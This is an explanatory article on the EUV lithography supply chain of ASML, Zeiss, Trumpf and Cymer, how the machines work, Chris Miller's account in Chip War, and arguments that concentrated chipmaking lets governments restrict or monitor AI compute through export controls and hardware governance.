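# The EUV supply chain of Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer in arguments about AI compute chokepoints

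## How does an EUV machine work, and what do Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer supply?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to the X-ray range. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI systems. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, outside suppliers provide about 80% of the materials in its products. Discussions of the hardest parts focus on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, lasers from the German company Trumpf, and light sources from Cymer, an American company that ASML now owns. Chris Miller's 2022 book *Chip War* made this dependence widely known, and writers on AI policy cite it as a reason to think that governments can restrict or monitor compute, the computing power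 behind AI. Whether that follows depends partly on what the three firms make and why others have found it so hard to make.

ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports €11.6 billion in revenue from them, or about €240 million each. Four of the 48 were "High-NA" machines, the newest type, which TrendForce's *ASML’s Magic Uncovered* (2025) prices at more than $350 million each. Some articles still give a price of $120 million, but that figure is out of date. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) gave it for that year's top model.

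### Why the wavelength matters

In lithography, a machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and optics project a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Developing the coating uncovers silicon in the shape of the pattern, and etching then cuts the pattern into the silicon. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares this process to developing a photograph. A chipmaker repeats the cycle dozens of times to build one chip.

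How fine a pattern can be depends on a short formula, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* sets out:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect, and k1 covers all other factors in the process. In a single exposure k1 cannot fall below 0.25, so once engineers have pushed it close to that limit, they have to enlarge the optics or shorten the wavelength to print smaller features.

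The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nanometres; in practice the machines reach 38. A standard EUV machine has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, so its optics gather light far less well than DUV lenses. But its wavelength is 14 times shorter, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives an actual resolution of 13 nanometres, and of 8 for the High-NA machines, whose larger mirrors raise the aperture to 0.55.

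Chipmakers can print features smaller than 38 nanometres with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, each time with a different part of the pattern. This is slower and costs more, and each extra exposure is another chance for misalignment. For the "7 nanometre" generation of chips, one EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV cycles (Works in Progress, *The world’s most complex machine*, 2026). The generation name is a label for a manufacturer's process, and no feature on the chip need measure 7 nanometres. DUV can therefore make some advanced chips despite its single-exposure limit, and it prints most of the layers even in chips that need EUV for the finest ones.

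AI chipmakers have a strong reason to use EUV, because it makes smaller transistors, so more fit in the same area and each chip can do more computing. According to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*, the most advanced graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work, have over 300 billion transistors. VerWey wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced AI chips contained parts made with EUV.

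### The light source and the drive laser

No lamp or laser can directly produce enough light at 13.5 nanometres for a factory, so Cymer's source turns tin into a plasma that emits it.

A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. Each droplet is 25 to 30 micrometres wide, narrower than most human hairs. A weak laser pulse flattens it into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then turns the pancake into a plasma of around 220,000°C, stripping up to 13 electrons from a tin atom, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes. The plasma gives off EUV light in every direction. A large curved mirror, the collector, catches part of this light and focuses it into the rest of the machine.

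Current sources do this 60,000 times a second, according to both ASML and Zeiss. Many accounts, including ASML's *Light and lasers* and Trumpf's pages, give 50,000, which is the rate of earlier machines. Even at that rate, the droplets were only 1.4 millimetres apart, and the laser had to hit each one twice.

The pulses come from Trumpf. Its paper *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* describes a carbon dioxide laser that amplifies pulses with a few watts of average power more than 10,000 times in five stages, to tens of kilowatts. Trumpf's usual carbon dioxide lasers deliver a few kilowatts in a continuous beam, which suits cutting steel. The EUV version needs far more power, delivered in pulses. Laser Focus World called it the most powerful laser ever built in series. In 2019 it produced 40 kilowatts, took ten weeks to assemble, and was so big that it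 stood on a separate floor below the machine.

Trumpf supplies the drive laser, which hits the tin with infrared light that is far too coarse to print a modern chip. Cymer supplies the light source, the apparatus that turns the tin into EUV light. It includes the droplet generator, the collector and the controls that make pulse and droplet meet. People often confuse the drive laser with the light source. TrendForce, for instance, heads its passage on Cymer "Laser Power Behind EUV". Cymer also makes a different kind of laser for DUV machines, which adds to the confusion.

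The laser and the light source have separate power ratings. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives up to 40 kilowatts for the laser, while the light source delivers hundreds of watts of EUV light. In 2019, roughly 40,000 watts of laser light produced about 200 watts of EUV light, or half of one per cent, and nearly all the rest became heat.

ASML's first prototype, from 2010, had a one-watt source, which showed that the idea worked but was too weak for a factory. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, which allowed 125 wafers an hour and made volume production possible. By February 2026 the strongest source in industrial use delivered 600 watts, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, partly by raising the droplet rate to 100,000 a second, but no machine on the market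 has that source yet.

Much of this progress came from working out how to treat the droplet. Switching from one pulse to two raised the yield of light. In joint work in the 2010s, ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halved the size of the droplets, which reduced the debris that settles on the collector and spoils it. ASML also had to stop the plasma from disturbing the laser that made it. A competitor could read about all of these fixes and still need years to get them working together continuously in a customer's factory. Even so, the source is the part with the most visible rivals. Van Gerven names three companies, Substrate, Tau Systems and xLight, that are working on other ways to make EUV light. With 1,000 watts now demonstrated, they would have to beat ASML on running time, electricity use or cost.

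### The mirrors

The machine then has to get the EUV light to the wafer, but almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass. The whole path therefore runs through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors won't work, because they reflect hardly any EUV light.

Zeiss's solution is a multilayer mirror, a stack of up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. (ASML gives the number as over 100.) Each molybdenum layer reflects a little of the light, and the silicon lets most of the rest through to the next one. A single layer reflects only about 1%, but the reflections add up if the layers are the right thickness. Light reflected one molybdenum-silicon pair deeper crosses that pair twice, so if the pair is about half a wavelength thick, just under 7 nanometres, this light comes back one full wavelength late. Its peaks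 then line up with the peaks of the light reflected above it. If the thickness drifts, the peaks no longer line up and the reflection weakens. According to van Gerven, such a stack can in theory reflect 74% of the light, and the record is 70.3%.

Each mirror loses about 30% of the light. The collector passes the light to an illumination system, which spreads it evenly over the mask. The mask is itself a multilayer mirror with the circuit pattern on top. The projection optics then shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. In *ASML*, the newsletter writer Frontier | Winston (2026) counts about eleven reflections in all. If each reflection keeps 70% of the light, about 2% survives (0.7^11).

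If a competitor's mirrors each reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, eleven of them would pass about 0.9% (0.65^11), less than half as much as eleven mirrors at 70%. Even at 69%, eleven mirrors would pass about 15% less light than at 70%.

Less light slows the machine, because every spot on the wafer needs a fixed dose. The current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, handles 220 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. If exposure took up all of that time, mirrors that reflect 65% of the light would bring it below 100. The real drop would be somewhat smaller, because the machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers. To make up the loss, the competitor would need a source about 2.3 times as powerful. For a 600-watt source that means nearly 1,400 watts, well above what ASML has demonstrated, and the mirrors would have to absorb the extra heat without deforming.

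The 2% is also a best case, because some mirrors reflect less than 70% of the light, and the mask pattern and a filter remove more. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) reported the ASML and Cymer team's target for a machine that would expose 100 wafers an hour. The source would have to produce more than 200 watts to put about 0.55 watts on the wafer, which is under 0.3%. The figure is old, but it suggests that the simple calculation overstates how much light reaches the wafer.

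Low reflectivity alone would make each chip slower and more expensive to produce, but it would still be possible to print fine features. The added expense might ruin a company, yet be tolerable for a government that wanted the chips badly enough. Errors in the shape of the mirror are more serious because they blur the image. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the highest bump would be 0.1 millimetres tall. ASML gives the figure as 1 millimetre in the same comparison, so it is best treated as an illustration. The actual deviations are smaller than an atom.

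Zeiss corrects the surface of each mirror with an ion beam that removes material atom by atom, then measures the result in vacuum chambers the size of a truck. According to Winston, a standard EUV mirror takes months to make and a High-NA mirror about a year. The finished optical system has more than 35,000 parts and weighs 3.5 tonnes. Zeiss has filed over 1,500 patents on EUV, but a newcomer would still have to learn to carry out the methods they describe.

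### How the three firms are tied to ASML

Cymer, based in San Diego, is the only one of the three that ASML owns outright. ASML bought it for about $2.5 billion in a deal that closed in 2013 (some accounts say 2012, when ASML announced it). ASML wanted to speed up work on the light source, which was delaying the whole project. TrendForce says ASML also wanted to keep Cymer out of competitors' hands. ASML still manufactures in San Diego, so a critical part of this Dutch machine comes from the United States.

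ASML's mirrors come from Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss group's semiconductor business, in Oberkochen in southern Germany. In November 2016 ASML agreed to buy 24.9% of Zeiss SMT for about €1 billion, and promised about €760 million more for research and investment, largely for the High-NA optics. Zeiss kept the majority. ASML describes the arrangement as exclusive and Zeiss SMT as its sole supplier of mirrors, collectors and lenses, so its DUV machines depend on Zeiss SMT too. In its report, ASML warns investors that if Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or stopped producing for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct [its] business."

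Trumpf, based in Ditzingen near Stuttgart, is an independent company tied to ASML by contracts and long-standing practice. The two companies open their books to each other and exchange staff. Peter Leibinger, Trumpf's co-owner and then its technology chief, has called the result a "virtually merged company". In 2019 Trumpf was the only supplier of the drive laser and had built a factory for it with ten production bays, enough for 50 systems a year.

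Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer get most of the attention, but the EUV machine and the process around it have other chokepoints. VerWey lists VDL, a Dutch company, as the maker of the vessel for the light source. He names two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, as suppliers of the blank plates that become EUV masks.

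## What does Chip War say about these suppliers, and does the account hold up?

Chris Miller, who teaches international history at Tufts University, wrote books on the Soviet and Russian economies before *Chip War*. He told EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022) that he became interested in chips by asking why the Soviet Union, which built atomic weapons and sent the first person into space, never mastered computing. The book appeared in October 2022, days before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and won that year's *Financial Times* business book award. According to Squatrito's review in *St. Antony's International Review*, its main argument is that control over semiconductors now shapes economic strength and military power.

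Miller describes the EUV supply chain mainly in chapter 39. His account holds up well in outline, but some of the numbers should be treated with caution. His most striking line on the subject, that EUV manufacturing "wasn't globalized, it was monopolized", applies less broadly than it seems to.

### How the technology ended up in the Netherlands

Much of the science came from American government laboratories, and Intel paid for a large part of it. Intel wanted to buy the machines rather than build them, but Miller explained on The Verge's podcast Decoder that no American firm could turn the research into a product.

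VerWey, who thanks Miller for feedback on his study, gives a fuller chronology. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT presented an image he had made with reflected soft X-rays, later renamed EUV, and his audience didn't seem to believe him. American reviewers harshly criticised a similar proposal from Bell Labs that year, arguing that chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. Intel's chief executive Andy Grove nevertheless approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. When the US Department of Energy stopped funding its own programme a few years later, Intel led a consortium called EUV LLC, which in 1997 committed $250 million to three national laboratories in exchange for rights to the results.

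The US government kept Japanese lithography firms out of the consortium because it feared their dominance. It let ASML join in 1999, after the company promised to build an American factory and to buy 55% of the components of its future EUV machines from American suppliers. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, the last American maker of lithography tools, with Intel's support.

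By 2012, when customers were evaluating its first EUV machines, ASML was short of cash, so it offered to sell shares to its biggest customers. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Miller calls EUV "one of the biggest technological gambles of our time" (p. 225, according to the extracts on steve.blog). The gamble went badly for Intel. By 2020 half of all EUV machines were in TSMC's factories, while Intel had barely begun to use them.

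Miller has sometimes made ASML's victory sound more inevitable than it was. In Odd Lots' *ASML, the Obscure Powerhouse at the Cutting Edge of Chip Technology*, a podcast from the year before the book, he said that Nikon chose in the 1990s not to commercialise EUV and that only ASML was willing to bet on it. VerWey's chronology contradicts this. Nikon worked on EUV alongside a rival electron-beam method, announced in 2007 that it would ship two EUV tools, and did not give up until 2011. Canon had dropped out by 2009. Marc Hijink's history *Focus: The ASML Way*, extracted on steve.blog (2026), says the two companies withdrew because they would not keep paying, although their engineers were just as capable.

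So ASML's monopoly is partly the result of politics and persistence, as well as physics. VerWey quotes the former head of EUV LLC, who thought shutting out the Japanese firms had prevented a competitive market. If the US government had decided differently, there might have been a second maker of EUV machines.

### A supply chain built for reliability

ASML made only about 15% of an EUV machine's components itself, according to an estimate its executive Frits van Houts gave Miller. That roughly fits ASML's own figure of 80% for outside materials. Miller argues that ASML's most important contribution was its skill in managing everyone else's work.

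His main example is the drive laser. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, which consists of long extracts from the book, describes how two Cymer engineers approached Trumpf in 2005 to ask whether it could build a laser strong enough to pulverise tin droplets. Trumpf already knew how to cool powerful lasers, using fans that floated on magnets and turned a thousand times a second, but it still needed ten years. Among other things, it had to work with partners to develop purer industrial diamonds for the windows through which the beam leaves the laser. Bits&Chips (2025) reported that Trumpf also had to change how it organised engineering projects. Zeiss had to hold its mirrors still as well as make them smooth, and it boasted that its mechanics and sensors could aim a laser at a golf ball on the moon.

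Miller writes that each Trumpf laser has 457,329 parts. Trumpf gives a count of more than 457,000, according to the Optics.org item *EUV complexity*, so the number probably comes from the company. Photonics Online (2025) reports that the redesigned laser, due to enter series production in 2026, still has more than 450,000. But VerWey puts the entire EUV machine at 100,000 parts, less than a quarter of Miller's figure for the laser alone. The two must count parts differently, perhaps because one includes every screw and the other treats a finished module as a single part. Miller's figure is weak evidence of how hard the laser is to copy.

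Miller says ASML manages its suppliers so closely because its machines have to be reliable. On Odd Lots, he said it was clear as early as the 1990s that EUV could make a chip, but the hard part was making millions of them, day and night, at an acceptable cost. A machine with so many parts runs only if each part lasts a very long time, so ASML had to design the supply chain as carefully as the machine.

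Some arithmetic shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose the machine stops whenever any part fails, and failures come at random. If N parts each last T hours on average, the machine will break down about every T/N hours. Miller reports a target of at least 30,000 hours for each component, which he calls around four years (it is nearer three and a half). If each of the laser's 457,329 parts lasted 30,000 hours on average, the laser would fail about every four minutes. For it to run a month between failures, the average part would have to last about 38,000 years, so only about one part in 38,000 could fail in any year.

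The 30,000 hours must therefore refer to larger modules, and most of the small parts inside them must practically never fail. In *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, a 2023 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Miller said that the average life of each part has to be "measured in the decades". Taken literally, that is still far too short, but the mistake doesn't weaken his argument because the true requirement is even stricter.

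ASML uses several methods to control its suppliers. Miller told Odd Lots that the company had around 4,000 suppliers and asked them about their own suppliers, although nobody could trace every component to its origin. ASML also signed exclusivity agreements, invested in some suppliers and bought others. *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy* (Hutcheson, 2025) lists its deals, which include Cymer, the stake in Zeiss's semiconductor business and, in 2020, the German optics firm Berliner Glas.

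Hijink writes that in 2013 Cymer, by then part of ASML, still made most of the droplet generator by hand, and half of the early generators didn't work. The nozzle that shoots out the tin clogs regularly, so customers need a steady supply of replacements. When Hijink wrote his book, only two women at the company could wind and solder the tiny wires around the nozzle.

Still, reliability explains close supervision better than it explains why ASML has only one supplier for each of the hardest parts. A second mirror maker would protect ASML if a fire shut down Zeiss. The small market seems a better explanation. ASML shipped 31 EUV machines in 2020 and 48 in 2025, and a second supplier would have to spend years and a lot of money to win part of so few orders. On Decoder, Miller gave cost as one reason for concentration across the chip industry. His other reason was that people can learn this work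 only by doing it, which gives existing firms a lead that no degree programme can close. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point about ASML and its suppliers, whose know-how comes from decades of testing, debugging and production failures.

According to Winston, ASML has exactly one *qualified* supplier for each of the hardest parts. "Sole supplier" therefore means the only company ASML has tested and approved for a part, not necessarily the only one that could ever make it. Some of the barrier is also contractual, because of the exclusivity agreements.

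### "Monopolized" or international?

The line about monopoly is on page 189. Miller then says that a single company managing a single supply chain would control the future of lithography. In the introduction, he compares ASML with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. He writes that OPEC's 40% share of world oil production "looks unimpressive" next to ASML's 100% share of EUV machine production.

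VerWey seems to contradict Miller, largely because Miller is asking who controls the finished machine and VerWey is asking who supplied the knowledge and the parts. VerWey agrees that one company has monopolised the tool, but describes the research community and supply chain behind it as globalised. Miller also writes that ASML's machines "weren't really Dutch", because crucial components came from California and Germany.

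They do differ over the word "global". Miller told EconoFact that he preferred "international", because a small number of countries control access to the technology. VerWey's own evidence supports this. The suppliers in his table come from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Canada, South Korea and Taiwan, and none is Chinese. The early research community was even narrower. Of about 300 contributors whom Kinoshita named for the years up to 1996, roughly 225 worked in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe.

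VerWey's stronger point is that governments could do a lot to help develop EUV while it was an obscure idea, but had little reason to guard it then. By the time it was worth guarding, it belonged to industry. The 1999 promise to buy American components was meant to satisfy people who objected to spending public money on a foreign company's product. VerWey argues that the promise later gave the United States an unplanned legal hold over the machines. On this account, the monopoly Miller describes looks less like a strategy and more like something governments discovered they could use.

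The comparison with OPEC is fair in terms of market share, but refusing to sell new EUV machines mostly limits growth, because machines already sold keep working for years. An oil embargo disrupts a country's existing activity, since the country burns its oil and has to buy more within weeks. ASML does keep some hold over the machines it has sold, because its staff stay on site and, as Miller said on Decoder, only ASML has the spare parts.

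Miller's claim that cutting-edge chips are "simply impossible to make" without EUV also needs a qualification, which he gave on Odd Lots. He said that a laboratory could make one of Apple's newest phone chips with older machines, but that the question was whether anyone could make a million of them. VerWey cites ASML's estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. So for that generation the barrier is cost and yield, and a buyer who cares little about cost may be able to get the chips without EUV.

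### Cymer, and a disputed temperature

*Chip War* correctly calls Cymer a subsidiary of ASML. Cymer was independent when its engineers went to Trumpf in 2005, but ASML has since bought it. Lists of ASML's three main suppliers usually put Cymer beside Zeiss and Trumpf, and counting it as a third independent company makes the supply chain look longer than it is. Cymer matters separately because it is in California, where American law applies to it directly.

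The temperature of the tin plasma is more confusing, though Miller's argument doesn't depend on it. He gives "around a half million degrees" (p. 226) without naming a scale, while Hijink gives 200,000 degrees and other accounts about 220,000°C. Miller may have meant Fahrenheit, which would close most of the gap, since half a million degrees Fahrenheit is about 278,000°C. His interviews are consistent with this. On Decoder he spoke of several hundred thousand degrees Fahrenheit, and he told Ezra Klein that the explosion was 40 or 50 times hotter than the surface of the sun, or roughly 220,000 to 275,000°C. However, ASML has published a figure of about 500,000 kelvin, which is almost the same in Celsius, so Miller may have used the company's number.

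The passage on Trumpf contains a plainer slip, at least as Energy Skeptic reproduces it. It states that the laser can hit 50 million tin drops a second, a thousand times the 50,000 that Miller gives elsewhere.

### The suppliers that a list of three leaves out

Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer supply the light and the mirrors. A factory also needs flawless masks, a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and equipment to inspect and handle both. VerWey's table shows how few firms provide some of these. The excerpt below omits steps with more competition.

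| What the factory or machine needs | Suppliers VerWey lists |
|---|---|
| Vessel for the light source | VDL (Netherlands) |
| Blank plates for masks | AGC, Hoya (both Japan) |
| Equipment to coat the blanks | Veeco, Applied Materials (both US) |
| Inspection of the blanks | KLA (US), Lasertec (Japan) |
| Review of mask defects | Lasertec (Japan), Zeiss (Germany) |
| Protective pods for masks | Entegris (US), Gudeng Precision (Taiwan) |
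| Machines that apply and develop photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (US) |

Lasertec is also one of the four firms that inspect finished masks. Photoresist itself is less concentrated. VerWey names seven suppliers, but three are Japanese and a fourth, the American firm Inpria, belongs to one of those three. Japan therefore plays a much larger role in EUV chipmaking than the usual story of a Dutch machine with German and American parts suggests.

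Most of these companies sell to chipmakers or mask makers, so they don't appear in an account of how ASML builds its machine. Yet some of them fit the comparison with oil better than ASML does. A factory that owns an EUV machine can run it without buying another, but it uses up photoresist with every wafer and must keep buying more.

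## How do single suppliers become an argument that AI compute can be controlled?

To get from this supply chain to the control of AI, a writer has to add a claim about what AI needs and another about what governments can do. The full argument runs like this:

1. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Chipmakers need EUV machines to make those chips in quantity.
3. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it depends on sole suppliers for the hardest parts.
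4. ASML and those suppliers sit in a few allied countries, mainly the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.
5. Those countries can therefore restrict who gets advanced compute, or monitor who has it.

Few writers spell out all five steps. Ezra Klein came close in the introduction to his 2023 interview with Miller on The Ezra Klein Show. He said that whoever controls semiconductors controls the future, and that he hadn't understood until he read *Chip War* that "semiconductors really can be controlled". Miller's wording in the interview was milder. He said that a couple of companies make the chips behind all AI training, and that this creates political influence, which the United States has tried to use. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over how close this influence comes to control.

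### Why compute, and why the machines that make it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the first and last steps. The paper, written by 19 people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

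- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and one estimate they cite put the number of data centres in the largest size class at around 140 in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
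- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their performance.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Here they name TSMC and ASML, and cite Miller for the decades and billions of dollars that EUV took to develop.

The first three properties belong to chips and data centres, and would mostly still hold if ten companies made EUV machines. EUV matters to the fourth, the concentration of the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues think that concentration also strengthens the other three, which seems right because fewer factories mean fewer places where unrecorded chips can enter circulation. They add two qualifications that people who cite them tend to omit. Substitutes for EUV might produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently, and the concentration itself could fade.

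The first premise also has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one. Control over advanced chips therefore constrains people who want to train a leading model from scratch, or run one for millions of users, much more than people who adapt an existing model.

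One argument for restricting chipmaking machines, and not only chips, is that American control over chip exports to China depends on China being unable to make such chips itself. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department, made this argument to a House subcommittee in November 2025 in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025). He called controls on chipmaking equipment the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China.

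McGuire's version of the argument is stronger than the usual one because it doesn't rest on EUV alone. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and he regards many of their tools as chokepoints, including the DUV machines that ASML could still sell to China. This addresses the weakness in the second premise, which is that DUV can print some advanced chips. But withholding every important tool requires several companies and at least three governments to agree on long lists of equipment, whereas withholding EUV machines requires dealing with only one company.

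McGuire wants an American lead over China, so he considers the controls successful if China has less compute. Sastry and colleagues are also interested in safety and public oversight, and for those purposes knowing who has compute can matter as much as denying it.

### Putting a number on concentration

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tries to measure how concentrated each step of the AI supply chain is. The paper uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It takes each supplier's share of the market, s, squares it and adds up the results:

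HHI = 10,000 × Σ s²

Writing shares as percentages removes the factor of 10,000, so the score is the sum of the squared shares. ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines, which gives the maximum score of 100² = 10,000. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, comes from three firms and scores 4,174, which matches shares of 57%, 22% and 21% (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

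| Step | Leading share | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | three largest firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

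US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800, and even design software exceeds that. Gallium's score is the only one in the table that measures concentration among countries rather than firms.

The score for EUV adds no evidence of ASML's power. Akimitsu cites Miller, among others, for the fact that ASML is the only maker, and notes that this puts the index at its ceiling "by construction". The comparisons are more useful. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, is nearly as concentrated as EUV and much closer to the finished product. China controls another chokepoint, gallium. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States the following year, so the allied countries in the argument are open to the same kind of pressure they can apply.

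The index also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu argues that this is settled for EUV because chipmakers have no substitute for the step. That is too strong for chips that DUV can also print. Counting immersion machines in the same market would hardly lower ASML's score, since Nikon is its only competitor there, as Dylan notes in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. But even if a seller holds the whole market, refusing to sell EUV machines may not stop a buyer that already owns good enough immersion machines. China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 alone, by McGuire's count.

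### Refusing to sell, and keeping watch

The phrase "restrict or monitor" in the fifth step covers two claims that need separate arguments. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu draws on, distinguish a chokepoint effect, where a state denies others access to a network it controls, from a panopticon effect, where it gathers information by watching what passes through the network. The EUV supply chain is much better suited to denying access than to monitoring.

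If ASML or the Dutch government refuses to allow the sale of an EUV machine, the buyer has no other supplier, and nobody needs to find out what the buyer meant to do with the chips. A key supplier could in principle have the same effect by refusing to sell to ASML, but only ASML can refuse one chipmaker while supplying the rest. Zeiss delivers its optics to ASML, so withholding them would cut off TSMC along with any country that a government wanted to target.

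EUV machines are easier to monitor because there are few of them. ASML recognized sales of 48 systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024, though a sale may not be recognized in the year the machine is delivered. When American officials suspected in 2026 that a machine had reached China, ASML replied that it could account for all of them. All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* gives the company's count as 314 in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. Each machine weighs around 180 tonnes and needs ASML's specialists to move it, and the company can automatically detect a lost connection, but outsiders still have to take ASML's word for most of this.

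Inspectors could track EUV machines much more easily than chips, because a machine weighs 180 tonnes and can help make millions of chips a year, each small enough to fit in a suitcase. Suppose one machine exposes 110 wafers an hour, half the rated speed of the current model, all year round. That is about 960,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and holds 60 large AI chips, the machine can help make about 48,000 wafers, or 2.9 million chips before the factory discards the defective ones. These inputs are only illustrative, but with output on that scale, a single missing machine would be a serious failure if its new owner could keep it running.

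By counting the machines, the inspector learns how many advanced chips the world could make. The same machines print phone processors and memory, and ASML expects both advanced processors and memory to drive its EUV sales in 2026. So the count doesn't show how many AI chips are made, who buys them or what they are used to train. It can also miss changes in capacity. ASML upgraded so many machines in customers' factories in 2025 that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new systems to installed ones. Those factories could print more wafers without adding a machine, and an inspector would need the upgrade records to notice.

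Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by purpose and by how close they are to working. Restrictions on EUV machines already exist, but they don't show how people use chips, and most of the tools that would are less ready. A registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction looks feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Meters inside the chip that count its operations still need research. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips have them.

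Denial might still help with monitoring. Ansari argues that all hardware governance depends on concentrated manufacturing, because governments need leverage over chipmakers to make them install such meters. A state that can withhold EUV machines could, at least in theory, supply them only in return for registries and meters. That would take five and a half to eight years on the estimate above. McGuire quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that China is 10 to 15 years from matching ASML's most advanced machines. That leaves enough time if he is right, but not if China needs only five years.

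Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer mainly strengthen the case for denial, because a rival that learned to assemble an EUV machine would still have to develop its own versions of their parts or persuade somebody to sell them. The suppliers also give more governments a role. Every machine needs a set of Zeiss optics and a Trumpf laser, so the suppliers' order books mostly duplicate what ASML already knows and add little to monitoring. The exception would be an order from someone other than ASML. A laboratory trying to build its own machine might approach Zeiss, Trumpf or one of their suppliers, and ASML would have no reason to hear of it.

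### Who holds the legal levers

The Netherlands has the most obvious means of control, because ASML needs a Dutch licence to export an EUV machine. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused to license EUV exports to China since 2019.

The United States has several levers over the EUV supply chain. Cymer's light source is an American export when it leaves San Diego for the Netherlands. According to Dylan, ASML also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, a legacy of research in American government laboratories. The broadest lever is the family of rules known as the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's own territory, but these rules extend American law to goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, software or tools. Each rule covers a particular combination of goods, destinations and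 users, according to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. The Bureau used this approach for advanced AI chips in October 2022 and extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology* sets out the equipment rule's two tests. A machine meets the product test if it comes from a plant that is itself a product of certain American technology, or if it contains something from such a plant. The other test is whether the seller knows that the machine is going to Macau or to one of a group of countries that includes China. Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, and McGuire says nobody can make an advanced chip without American technology. On his reading,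 an ASML machine would meet the product test even if Cymer moved to the Netherlands.

But the rule exempts goods from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The US government can withdraw that exemption, so for ASML the rule has worked mainly as a threat. One former American official described it to Dylan as a "pistol on the table".

German and European rules cover Zeiss and Trumpf. The EU keeps a common list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Goods on the list need a licence from a national government to leave the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025). The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that an update effective November 2025 added lithography equipment and EUV masks.

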